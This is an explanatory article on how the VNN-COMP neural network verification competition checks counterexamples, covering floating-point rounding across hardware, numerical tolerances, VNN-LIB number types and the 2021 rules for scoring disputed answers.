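# How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples: numerical tolerances, penalties and disputed results

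## The competition, its file formats and its two answers

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, is a yearly contest between neural network verifiers. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a required behaviour and either proves that the network behaves that way on every input in some region or finds an input on which it doesn't. A committee of researchers organises the competition, with Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University as general chairs. The VNN-COMP website lists competitions from 2020 onwards, with a 2019 workshop as the forerunner.

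Interest in such programs grew because, as is well known, a change to an input that a person may not notice can completely alter a network's output. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for wanting mathematical guarantees before a network is used in a safety-critical system. Ordinary testing can't provide such guarantees because it covers only the inputs somebody thought of trying.

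The organisers presented the results of the seventh edition in Lisbon in July 2026. That edition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An instance is one network, one specification and one time limit, and the organisers group related instances into benchmarks. The smallest networks had about a hundred parameters and the largest had 138 million. A tool that used up every time limit would have run for 147.5 hours. Right answers earn points and wrong ones lose many times more, so the organisers need a way to tell them apart.

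### What a verifier has to decide

Write N for the network, D for the region of allowed inputs and B for the set of bad outputs. The property that somebody wants to establish is

for every x in D, N(x) is not in B.

The verifier works on the opposite statement:

there is an x in D such that N(x) is in B.

If the second statement is true, any such x is a counterexample to the first; otherwise, the property holds. The region D usually contains infinitely many inputs, or at least far too many to try one by one.

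A very small classifier shows both outcomes. It has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, which could be the brightness of the two pixels of a tiny image. From them it computes two scores:

y₀ = max(x₀ − x₁, 0) and y₁ = max(x₁ − x₀, 0).

The function max(·, 0), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is very common in neural networks. The network picks the class with the higher score. On the image (0.7, 0.4) the scores are 0.3 and 0, so it picks class 0. Does it still pick class 0 if each pixel may change by up to 0.1?

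The allowed inputs now form a box where x₀ runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and x₁ from 0.3 to 0.5. The bad outputs are those where class 1 scores at least as high as class 0 (y₁ ≥ y₀). Inside the box, x₀ − x₁ is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so y₀ is always at least 0.1 and y₁ is always 0. No bad output exists. This bound covers every point in the box, while testing even a million images would leave some points unchecked.

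If each pixel can change by up to 0.2 instead, the box includes the input (0.5, 0.6). At that input, class 0 scores 0 and class 1 scores 0.1, so the verifier can return it as a counterexample.

At 0.15, the box touches the line x₀ = x₁ only at the corner (0.55, 0.55), where both scores are 0. A tie satisfies "at least as high", so this corner is the only counterexample in the box, and a rounding error in the last digit could be enough to disqualify it.

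Real verifiers apply the same kind of reasoning to networks with looser bounds and thousands of ReLUs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes one standard procedure. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs zero), and once all of them are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations. The verifier first ignores the ReLUs and gives the linear part to a solver. If the linear part has no solution, the property holds. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLUs, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks one ReLU, splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case, and repeats the procedure on each. The tree of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so much of a verifier's work goes into computing tighter bounds, which can show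 that a ReLU is always active or always inactive and so avoid a split, as the bound on x₀ − x₁ did for both ReLUs in the ±0.1 box above.

Most tools also run a quick search for counterexamples first, using the same methods attackers use to find inputs that fool a network. If the search finds one, the instance is finished. Brix and colleagues point out that a failed search proves nothing, since it may have looked in the wrong places. Tools can also run out of time or answer "unknown", which neither earns nor loses points.

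### Why "sat" is the bad news

The competition's two answers are sat (satisfiable) and unsat (unsatisfiable). The specification describes a violation, so sat means that some input produces the violation and the network is unsafe, while unsat means that no input does and the network is safe. Newcomers tend to reverse the two because "sat" sounds as if the network satisfied its requirement.

The convention comes from logic solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. Such a solver is suited to finding an x that meets a condition, so a statement about every x has to be entered as its negation. VNN-LIB, the language in which the competition writes its specifications, inherits this convention. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that VNN-LIB supports only satisfaction queries, so the person who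 writes the specification must negate the property by hand.

For the small classifier with the box of ±0.1, the specification comes out like this, in the notation of a sample that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, print:

```
; the allowed inputs
(assert (and (<= 0.6 X0) (<= X0 0.8)))
(assert (and (<= 0.3 X1) (<= X1 0.5)))

; the violation: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0
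(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

X0 and X1 are the network's inputs, Y0 and Y1 are its outputs, and all the lines must hold at once. The desired property was that class 0 scores strictly higher than class 1, so its negation includes a tie.

With ten classes, the negation of "the right class beats all nine others" is "at least one of the nine others does as well or better", which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Brix and colleagues give an example from ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. When another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network should rank neither "strong left" nor "strong right" as the worst option. The network violates this property if it ranks either of them worst.

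### Two files and a rented machine

The network's weights and layers are stored separately from the specification above, in a file format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). The ONNX project describes it as an open format with a common set of operators, the basic steps that make up a machine-learning model, so that a model made in one software framework can run in another. The competition has used ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications since its second edition, in 2021.

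Roy and colleagues explain that the network stays outside the specification so that the verifier can work on the same file that engineers would deploy. A copy rewritten in the language of logic might differ from that file. However, the meaning of a specification then depends on N(x), the output that the ONNX file computes, and ONNX has no formal semantics, that is, no mathematically exact account of what each operation returns. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed file runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB gave specification writers no way to say which of the two they meant.

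*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and in 2026 every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a 2.0 version of its specifications. An author now declares a number type for each input and output. A type such as float32 commits the solver to floating-point arithmetic of that precision. The type "real" lets the solver reason about real numbers, and an author who chooses it accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs. A specification can also refer to several networks, or to two copies of the same network, which are needed to express a property such as "raising this input never lowers that output".

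The organisers run every tool on machines rented from Amazon Web Services. In 2020 they let teams use their own hardware, and Brix and colleagues report machines with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, which made the results impossible to compare. Since 2021 each team has chosen from a short list of machines that cost about the same to rent. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, put the price that year at around three dollars an hour, apart from one much weaker machine. For that price a team can choose a machine with a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations in parallel, or one with a larger number of ordinary processor cores. In 2026 ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual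 processors and no GPU.

### One answer is easy to check

Suppose a tool answers sat on the small classifier with the box of ±0.2 and reports the input (0.5, 0.6). Anyone can quickly confirm that both numbers lie in the box and that the network's scores for this input are 0 and 0.1. The check doesn't depend on how the tool found the input or whether the tool has bugs. Even for a network with 138 million parameters, it takes only one run of the network. The organisers do this run, called the reference execution, with ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files.

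An unsat answer is a single word, and the rules don't require the proof that the organisers would need to check it. Such proofs exist. For the splitting procedure described earlier, a proof consists of the whole tree of cases, with a short calculation at the end of each branch to show that the branch is impossible. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) argue for these proofs in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, partly because rounding can lead a verifier to a false unsat, and an independent checker would find the error at the faulty branch.

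*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. For the toy network with three hidden neurons that Isac and colleagues use as an illustration, the proof needs two intermediate results, each with its own proof, and a final calculation, whereas a counterexample would have been two numbers. Their method for discarding the unused parts of a proof cut its size by 37 to 82 percent on average, depending on the benchmark, and slowed the verifier by 7 to 20 percent. They also say that there have been only a handful of attempts to make verifiers produce proofs.

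Better engineering probably won't remove the gap entirely. The verification problem is NP-hard, so a wide class of search problems can be rewritten as verification problems. If every unsat answer had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, then so would every negative answer in that class, and most complexity theorists believe this is false.

The organisers take unsat answers largely on trust. In the 2026 main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, 1,982 of them with unsat answers. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and answers unsat when it finds no violation. This method is "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description, but SobolBox was still credited with 204 unsat answers in the results. Ladner and colleagues mention compulsory proofs only as a longer-term goal.

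Except in a few benchmarks built around a known answer, the organisers cannot look up the right answer, because each instance is an open problem until some tool solves it. When one tool answers sat and another unsat on the same instance, at least one of them is wrong, and the organisers have only the tools' output to judge from.

Since 2022 the rules have settled this by placing the burden of proof on the tool that answers sat. The organisers "deem it correct exactly if it produces a valid counterexample". If the reported input passes the check, the sat answer is right and every unsat answer on that instance is wrong. If the input fails, or the tool reports none, the sat answer counts as incorrect.

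Putting the burden of proof on the tool that answers sat is sensible, since only that tool can produce evidence that is easy to check. But an unsat answer, even a false one, is then accepted unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool can also lose with a correct sat answer if the counterexample it reports is invalid. In the box of ±0.15, for example, the tie at (0.55, 0.55) is the only counterexample, so the true answer is sat. If a tool answers sat but reports (0.551, 0.55), the organisers would mark the answer as incorrect, because class 0 still scores higher there, 0.001 to 0.

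## How rounding decides whether an input counts as a counterexample

The input (0.551, 0.55) misses the violation by 0.001, and would do so on any computer. If it missed by only 0.0000002, the verdict could depend on which processor ran the network. Computers round the result of almost every addition and multiplication, and two machines that run the same network don't always round in the same places.

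Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign, eight set the scale and the rest hold the digits, which gives 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. Between 0.5 and 1 it is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Just above 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, it is 2. The number 16,777,217 doesn't exist in this format, so a computer that adds 1 to 2²⁴ gets 2²⁴ back, and the order of a sum starts to matter:

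(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Both equal 1 in exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use the same three numbers in *No Soundness in the Real World* to show the effect of precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, which has 53 significant binary digits, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ comes out as 1.

A neuron may add up hundreds or thousands of products, and the computer rounds the partial sums. The errors are usually tiny, but they change the last digits of most values in the network, and every later layer computes with those values.

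### One input, two margins

The small classifier violates its property when class 1 scores at least as high as class 0, or y₁ − y₀ ≥ 0. The difference y₁ − y₀ is the margin by which an output meets this constraint, and it is negative when the output falls short.

With a larger network and the same constraint, two machines can disagree about whether an input is a counterexample even though neither is faulty. In an invented example, a tool finds an input with a margin of +3 × 10⁻⁷ on its own GPU, answers sat and reports the input. The organisers run the same network file on that input on an ordinary processor and get −2 × 10⁻⁷. If the two scores lie between 0.5 and 1, class 1 is about five steps of the 32-bit format ahead on the GPU and about three steps behind on the processor.

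A tolerance t relaxes the check from "margin at least 0" to "margin at least −t". The last row of the table is for the small classifier again, but with a box of ±0.14999.

| Margin | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Tolerance 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 × 10⁻⁷ (tool's GPU) | accept | accept | accept |
| −2 × 10⁻⁷ (organisers' processor) | reject | accept | accept |
| −2 × 10⁻⁵ (small classifier, box of ±0.14999) | reject | reject | accept |

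With no tolerance, the tool loses points because of the organisers' hardware. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ removes the disagreement and makes the input a borderline counterexample, meaning that its reference output meets the constraint only within the tolerance.

The last row shows how too large a tolerance can lead to a wrong verdict. In the box of ±0.14999, class 1 comes closest to winning at the corner (0.55001, 0.54999), where class 0 still leads by 2 × 10⁻⁵. That lead is hundreds of rounding steps, so the property holds and the correct answer is unsat. A check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would accept the corner as a counterexample and mark every correct unsat answer as wrong. The tolerance has to be larger than the disagreement between machines and smaller than the margins by which true properties hold. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ meets both conditions in this example, but no single value is guaranteed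 to meet them for every network in a competition.

Real networks have inputs like this. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in the slides for *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, start from an image that a network labels "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. They then search for an image between two classes. For the one they show, both Intel processors give "shirt" at 0.50000011, while the AMD processor gives "coat" at 0.49999996.

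Few ordinary images lie so close to a boundary, but a search for counterexamples may well stop as soon as the margin turns positive. Borderline inputs are therefore probably much more common in a verification competition than in everyday use.

### Where the differences come from

Processors add in different orders because they add several numbers at once. A single instruction can add two rows of numbers position by position. Suppose a neuron has to add 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and 1. Adding from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic loses the first 1 to rounding and gives 1. A processor that works on two positions at a time computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) and (1 + 1), then adds the results and gets 2. The length of the row depends on the processor model. A 256-bit instruction handles eight 32-bit numbers, and a 512-bit one handles sixteen. Schlögl and colleagues found that processors with the same output had the same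 set of these instructions.

The number of cores also matters, since each core adds up its own share before the processor combines the shares. Using more cores can reduce the differences between machines. Across nine processor designs, Schlögl and colleagues counted five different outputs with two cores and only three with 16 or more, because each core's share had become too small for the widest instructions. A GPU splits its sums among far more workers. The same experiments ruled out one possible cause of differences on GPUs, which is that the GPU combines the workers' results in whatever order they finish, changing the answer from run to run.

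Another difference comes from the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end. Without it, the processor rounds the product and then the sum. If a and b are both 1 + 2⁻¹² and c is −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), the exact product is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴, but rounding to a 32-bit float drops the last term. Separate steps therefore return 0, while the fused instruction returns 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

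Recent Nvidia GPUs have a deliberately less precise mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs of a multiplication to 10 binary digits after the point and then adds the products in ordinary 32-bit precision. In this mode 0.1 becomes about 0.099976, an error about 16,000 times larger than in the full 32-bit format. ONNX Runtime's *CUDA Execution Provider*, the documentation for running ONNX files on Nvidia GPUs, lists TF32 as on by default, with a switch to turn it off since version 1.18. The developers of ONNX Runtime later noted that the switch has no effect on a newer way of computing convolutions, so users have to set an environment variable instead. The results of a GPU run with default settings can therefore differ from those of an ordinary processor by much more than the last digit.

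A convolution slides a small grid of weights over an image and adds up the products at each position. Software can compute it directly, as one large matrix multiplication, with a Fourier transform, or with the Winograd method, which transforms the image and the weights so that fewer multiplications are needed. All four methods give the same result on real numbers, but the Fourier and Winograd transforms introduce rounding errors of their own.

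GPU software usually times the available methods and uses the fastest. TensorFlow times each method once before the first run, so other work on the machine can change which one it picks. Schlögl and colleagues ran one network in TensorFlow 33 times on a single Nvidia P100 and saw six different sequences of methods, which led to four different outputs. ONNX Runtime also chooses by benchmarking unless the user turns this off.

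The runtime may also rewrite the network before running it. According to the ONNX Runtime project, all of the runtime's graph optimisations are on by default. The documentation of ort, a Rust interface to ONNX Runtime, lists several that merge two steps into one. For example, a convolution is often followed by a normalisation step that multiplies its result by a constant, and the runtime can save time by multiplying the weights by that constant in advance.

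Merging a constant into a weight can change the computed result, as arithmetic rounded to three significant digits shows. With a weight of 1.23, an input of 4.56 and a constant of 7.89, multiplying the weight by the input first gives 1.23 × 4.56, which rounds to 5.61, and 5.61 × 7.89 then rounds to 44.3. If the constant is merged into the weight first, 1.23 × 7.89 rounds to 9.70, and 9.70 × 4.56 then rounds to 44.2. The documentation describes these rewrites as "semantics-preserving" because the formulas are mathematically equivalent, but rounding can still change the last digit of the result. Schlögl and colleagues left this sort of hardware-specific rewriting switched off, so their measurements don't include it.

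Finally, a tool may work in 64 bits while the network file runs in 32. The tool's margin can then be more accurate than the organisers' and still lead to a rejected counterexample, because the reference execution is what counts. Even two 64-bit machines can disagree. The slides by Schlögl and colleagues add √2, e and π in two different orders, and the totals differ in the sixteenth digit. (The slide labels the numbers as 32-bit, but the digits it prints are those of 64-bit numbers.)

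### How large the deviations are

Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, using the same software and inputs on each. The 75 configurations produced up to 26 different outputs. The CPUs accounted for between 3 and 16 of these, depending on the network, and each CPU gave the same output on every run. No two GPUs gave the same output, and 39 of the 99 outputs recorded on GPUs varied between runs.

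They measured how closely the machines' results agreed by counting the matching leading binary digits, up to a maximum of 23. In single convolution layers, this number fell as the layer grew from a thousand multiplications to a hundred million, and in the largest layers at least one value had no matching digits. The absolute difference can still be tiny, since a value close to zero can double while moving by less than a millionth. But the margin of a borderline input is also close to zero, because it is the difference between two almost equal scores. Subtracting the scores cancels the digits on which the machines agree and leaves those on which they disagree.

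One network run on 14 processor configurations gave nine different outputs in 32 bits, four in 64 bits and three in 16 bits. Higher precision reduces the number because rounding errors shrink, while lower precision does so because coarse rounding hides small differences. Schlögl and colleagues found the pattern of which machines agreed at the lower precision "rather chaotic".

These results all come from image classifiers run in TensorFlow 2.5.0. ONNX Runtime is implemented differently, so the exact counts don't carry over to the competition, though most of the mechanisms do. ONNX Runtime's own tests, which compare each operator's outputs with expected values and allow small differences, give some evidence of how large the errors can be. *Support per-test tolerances for ONNX tests*, a 2022 change to ONNX Runtime, was needed because a Fourier-transform operator was off by about 5 × 10⁻⁵. An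 output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would cover that error, but 10⁻⁶ wouldn't.

Szász and colleagues designed a network to see how large the disagreement could get. They took a classifier for handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They connected the neuron so that one of these two values shifts all the class scores by one place. The network then classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in one precision and 0.11 percent in the other.

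The output of another of their networks depends on the order of addition. Its extra neuron adds fifteen 1s interspersed with large numbers that cancel each other. Adding from left to right loses every 1 to rounding and gives 0, while many other orders give a larger sum. On the same GPU and software (PyTorch), this network classified 0.11 percent of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11 percent when it processed them in groups of ten.

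They then gave the networks to eight verifiers. None detected the precision trick, and most declared 97 of the first 100 test images safe, as many as for the unmodified classifier. One of the eight was β-CROWN, part of the same software framework as α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier can analyze the network's formula correctly and still be wrong about how the network behaves when it runs. Jia and Rinard had already warned in 2021, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that a reliable verifier must account for the running network's floating-point arithmetic.

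These networks are artificial, and Szász and colleagues admit that the huge weights make the added neurons easy to spot. The networks are weak evidence of how often rounding causes problems in benchmarks that weren't designed to exploit it. But rounding can change the output of some networks by any amount, so no tolerance small enough to be useful can work for every network. Using a fixed tolerance means assuming that the competition's networks behave more like the ones Schlögl and colleagues measured.

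### Rounding on the input side

Rounding also affects the check that a reported input lies inside the allowed region. Suppose a specification contains the line

(assert (<= X0 0.1))

and a tool that works in 32 bits wants to put X0 exactly on this bound. The decimal number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal one. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.10000000149, so the tool's input exceeds the bound by 1.49 × 10⁻⁹. If the organisers' program reads the bound in 32 bits too, it rounds it to the same value and accepts the input. If it reads the bound in 64 bits, it gets a number much closer to 0.1 and finds the input too large.

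Whether rounding puts an input out of bounds depends on the number. The nearest 32-bit number to 0.7 is about 0.69999999, which is fine when 0.7 is an upper bound but too small when it is a lower one. Solvers and attacks often end up at the bounds because a linear function over a box reaches its extremes at the corners.

In the small classifier with the box of ±0.15, input rounding determines whether the answer is sat or unsat. Over the real numbers it is sat, and the only counterexample is the corner (0.55, 0.55). But 0.55 has no exact binary form. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.55000001, which is above the upper limit for x₁, and the next one down is about 0.54999995, which is below the lower limit for x₀. If the bounds are read as exact decimals, the box therefore contains no 32-bit counterexample and the answer is unsat. Rounding the bounds to 32 bits as well allows both coordinates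 to be 0.55000001, so the scores tie and the answer is sat.

Most instances aren't this sensitive to rounding, and a tool can usually avoid the problem by rounding inwards. For the bound of 0.1, it would use 0.09999999 and lose less than a hundred-millionth of the range. It can then check its input against the bounds before reporting it. This check doesn't involve the network or depend on the hardware, as long as the rules state how to read the bounds.

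### An output tolerance and an input tolerance do different jobs

A tool can't perform the same check on its output. It can compute the margin on its own machine, but the last digits may differ in the reference execution. An output tolerance allows for this. The reported input is still inside the region that the specification describes, and the organisers accept only that another machine might have computed a slightly different output for it.

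An input tolerance instead lets the tool search outside the region. Consider a network with one input and one output,

y = max(1000x − 100, 0),

and a specification that asks for an x between 0 and 0.1 with y ≥ 0.05. Everywhere in this range, 1000x − 100 is at most 0, so y is 0 and the instance is unsat. The best possible margin is −0.05, far beyond the reach of rounding, and an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴ changes nothing.

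If each input bound can also be missed by the same 10⁻⁴, the tool can report x = 0.1001, which gives y = 0.1 and a margin of +0.05. That is well above zero, so the instance now counts as sat. A verifier that had correctly proved the original property would lose points for answering unsat.

An input tolerance can cause a larger output error when the network has a steeper slope. If the output changes by up to L for each unit of input, an input tolerance of t can change the output by up to L × t. In this example, L is 1,000. In a network with many inputs, the tool can also use the tolerance on all of them at once. If a specification lets each pixel change by one brightness level out of 255, or about 0.0039, an input tolerance of 10⁻⁴ widens that allowance by about 2.5 percent for every pixel.

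A much smaller input tolerance would be less harmful. The 32-bit version of 0.1 is 1.49 × 10⁻⁹ too large, which raises y in this example by at most 0.0000015. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would allow for this storage error without making the instance sat, though a tool that can round inwards doesn't strictly need even that much.

An output tolerance can also turn unsat into sat, as the box of ±0.14999 showed, but it is easier to justify. Without one, a tool could lose points for a hardware-dependent difference that it could not predict. Such cases came up in the 2025 edition.

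### What a number means in VNN-LIB

Whether an input is a counterexample also depends on whether the specification is about the formula or the program that runs it. The two can behave differently even for a function as simple as SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which networks sometimes use in place of functions that take more compute. On the real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic.

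At x = 15 the result is 15/16, or exactly 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286 the computer first adds 1. The sum, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator slightly too large, so the division gives 0.93749994, which is less than the result at x = 15 even though the input is larger.

Suppose a specification asks for two inputs where the larger one gives the smaller output. The right answer is unsat if SoftSign is treated as a formula over the real numbers, but sat if it is treated as a 32-bit program, with 15 and 15.00000286 as the counterexample. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB doesn't specify which treatment to use, so a verifier that worked with real numbers and one that worked with 32-bit numbers could give opposite answers without either violating the standard. Version 1.0 also has no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues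 report that solvers interpret the language in incompatible ways.

The number types in version 2.0 settle this example, and their rules also remove the ambiguity about bounds. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the language never converts between types automatically. If X is declared as float32, the 0.1 in (<= X 0.1) is also a float32 number, so nobody can compare a 32-bit input with a more precise version of the bound. For the box of ±0.15, only the two readings that make the instance sat remain, assuming that 0.55 rounds to the nearest 32-bit number as usual.

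That assumption is necessary because Roy and colleagues leave some of the definitions to the network format. Their "network theory" lists everything that a format such as ONNX has to supply: its number types, which written numbers belong to each type, how comparison and arithmetic work, and what function a network file computes. Each version of ONNX can then have its own theory, so VNN-LIB doesn't have to change whenever ONNX does.

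ONNX doesn't yet provide the last item on that list. A working group has been writing exact definitions for part of the format since 2024, but in 2026 the definitions still had no release date. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX files leave out implementation details that a verifier would need. Declaring float32 therefore fixes the number format but not the order in which a machine adds the numbers. The GPU with the margin of +3 × 10⁻⁷ and the processor with −2 × 10⁻⁷ both use 32-bit numbers, so the declaration doesn't determine which margin is right.

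Szász and colleagues suggest instead defining the output for an input as the set of all results that the deployed system might produce. A property then holds only if every result in the set satisfies it. By that definition, the disputed input is a genuine counterexample for anyone who might use either machine, because one of the two results violates the property. This definition seems closer to what a safety engineer would want to know, but it is much harder to check because a single reference execution gives only one result in the set.

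VNN-LIB 2.0 assumes that each input has a single result and allows no tolerance, so an input is a solution only if every assertion is true. Any tolerance has to come from the competition's rules. Since 2026, the competition has checked inputs exactly and put borderline counterexamples in a separate class.

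## 2021 and 2022: from comparing tools' answers to requiring counterexamples

In 2021 the organisers didn't check counterexamples, because tools didn't have to submit any. A tool answered "holds" (unsat) or "violated" (sat), and the organisers recorded the answer and the running time. In the published results, an entry such as "6.4 (h)" means that a tool answered "holds" after 6.4 seconds.

When two tools disagreed, the organisers had to decide which answer to accept. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, admit that they hadn't expected this problem. They dealt with it by comparing the tools' answers with each other.

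### What an answer was worth in 2021

A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 100 for an incorrect one. A sat answer earned only 1 point if random tests or a simple attack had already found a violation, presumably because finding it again proved little about a verifier. The fastest tool on each instance got 2 extra points and the second fastest got 1, so a tool could earn more for speed than for the answer when a violation was easy to find.

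These values make guessing a bad idea. A tool that is right with probability p can expect

10p − 100(1 − p)

points from an answer, which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. For an easy violation the threshold is 100/101, or about 99 percent. A tool with any serious doubt does better to answer "unknown" and get nothing. But the organisers didn't know the true answers either, so in a dispute a tool needed the other tools to agree with it, whether or not it was right.

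The effect of a penalty also depended on the benchmark. The organisers scored each tool as a percentage of the best tool's points on that benchmark, then added up the benchmark scores. On the oval21 benchmark the best tool had only 164 points, so a 100-point penalty equalled 61 percent of the top score. On ACAS Xu, where the best tool had 1,910 points, the same penalty equalled about 5 percent. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark scored 0 there, which limited how much penalties could lower its overall score.

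### Voting and odd-one-out

Bak and colleagues considered two ways to settle a conflict. Under voting, the answer that most tools give counts as correct, and tools that gave the other answer get the penalty. If the vote is tied, the organisers ignore the instance. Under odd-one-out, a tool gets the penalty only if it alone disagrees with the rest. If at least two tools gave each answer, or if only two tools answered and they disagree, the organisers ignore the instance.

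Suppose five tools, A to E, run on the small classifier with the box of ±0.2. The correct answer is sat, since class 1 wins 0.1 to 0 at the input (0.5, 0.6). Tool E finds this input and answers sat. Tools A to D share faulty code for computing bounds, so they answer unsat.

Under voting, unsat wins four to one, so E loses 100 points and the other tools get 10 each. The odd-one-out rule gives the same result because E is the only tool that disagrees. E has a counterexample simple enough to check with a pocket calculator, but the rules include no way to submit it.

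The methods differ if D doesn't have the fault and, like E, answers sat. Voting then penalises D and E, the only two tools that are right. Odd-one-out ignores the instance, so no tool gains or loses anything.

If only A and E answer, the vote is tied and both methods ignore the instance. E then misses the 10 points it should have earned, and A avoids a 100-point penalty. If a third tool with A's fault also answers, E is outvoted and loses 100 points under either method.

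| Wrong answers (unsat) | Right answers (sat) | Voting | Odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | right tool loses 100 | right tool loses 100 |
| 3 | 2 | both right tools lose 100 | ignored |
| 2 | 1 | right tool loses 100 | right tool loses 100 |
| 1 | 1 | ignored | ignored |

A majority vote is good evidence only if the tools make their mistakes independently, and many of the 2021 tools shared code or methods. Debona was a modified copy of VeriNet, another entrant. The oval tool relied on the β-CROWN method, which was also a main part of α,β-CROWN. Five of the twelve teams used the same commercial solver, Gurobi. A fault in a shared component could have produced several wrong votes at once.

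Rounding could have had the same effect. According to Bak and colleagues' list of tools, only ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, used arithmetic that accounts for rounding errors, and only until it called an outside solver. On an instance where rounding decides the answer, ERAN could have been the only tool to disagree with the others, even though it handled rounding most carefully.

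The more basic problem is that a vote gives sat and unsat answers equal weight, even though one valid counterexample proves that the answer is sat, however many tools answered unsat.

### Fifty-eight mismatches

The organisers counted 58 mismatched answers under odd-one-out. Marabou had 26, Debona 14, NNV 12, NV.jl 5 and Venus 1. Bak and colleagues list them as "Mismatched (Incorrect) Results", but they call both methods imperfect and say the mismatching tool may have been correct.

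The published scores show that all 26 of Marabou's mismatches were on one benchmark, verivital, which has two handwritten-digit classifiers with pooling layers (layers that replace a group of neighbouring values by their average or maximum). Marabou earned 340 points there for 34 correct answers, with no speed bonus, and 26 penalties brought its score down to −2,260.

The credited answers show which way the tools disagreed. α,β-CROWN got credit for all 60 instances in the benchmark, 53 as unsat and 7 as sat. Marabou got credit for 27 unsat answers and 7 sat answers, so on the other 26 instances it must have answered sat where the other tools answered unsat.

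A single fault in how Marabou handled these networks would explain so many errors in one place, but Bak and colleagues don't identify the cause and leave it to a follow-up study. If counterexamples had been required, Marabou would have had to report 26 inputs, and the organisers could have decided the scores without such a study by running the network on each input in a few seconds.

NNV disagreed in the opposite direction on the same benchmark, answering unsat on all 7 instances where the accepted answer was sat. A counterexample from any other tool would have proved NNV wrong without a vote.

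The mismatches affected the ranking less than you might expect from their number. Marabou came fifth with 339 points overall, and would still have been well behind the fourth-place tool with a perfect 100 on verivital. The order of the tools just above Marabou was much less certain.

### Why two tools shared third place

ERAN and oval both received a third-place award because their order depended on how the organisers calculated the scores. One cause was start-up time, since a tool may need several seconds to load its software and reserve a GPU. The organisers measured this overhead on trivial networks, took the shortest time and subtracted it from every run.

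ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start with the GPU, which it used on most but not all benchmarks, and 3.7 seconds without it. The original calculation subtracted the shorter time from every run, so ERAN's GPU runs appeared 3.4 seconds too slow and it lost speed bonuses. After the results were presented, tool authors gave feedback, and the organisers added a second calculation with a separate overhead for each mode.

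| Tool | One overhead per tool | Separate overheads |
|---|---|---|
| oval | 582.0 | 581.8 |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 |

With one overhead per tool, oval led by 0.9 points, less than one percent of a single benchmark's top score. The gap was small enough that the choice between voting and odd-one-out could also change the order, as Bak and colleagues confirm. They don't give the scores under voting or say which instances made the difference. Neither tool had a mismatch under odd-one-out, so the change must have come from instances that one method scored and the other ignored, or from changes in other tools' points.

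The overhead changed ERAN's score by 62 points, so it mattered far more than the conflict rule. But that rule alone could have decided an award, and nobody had a principled reason to prefer one method over the other.

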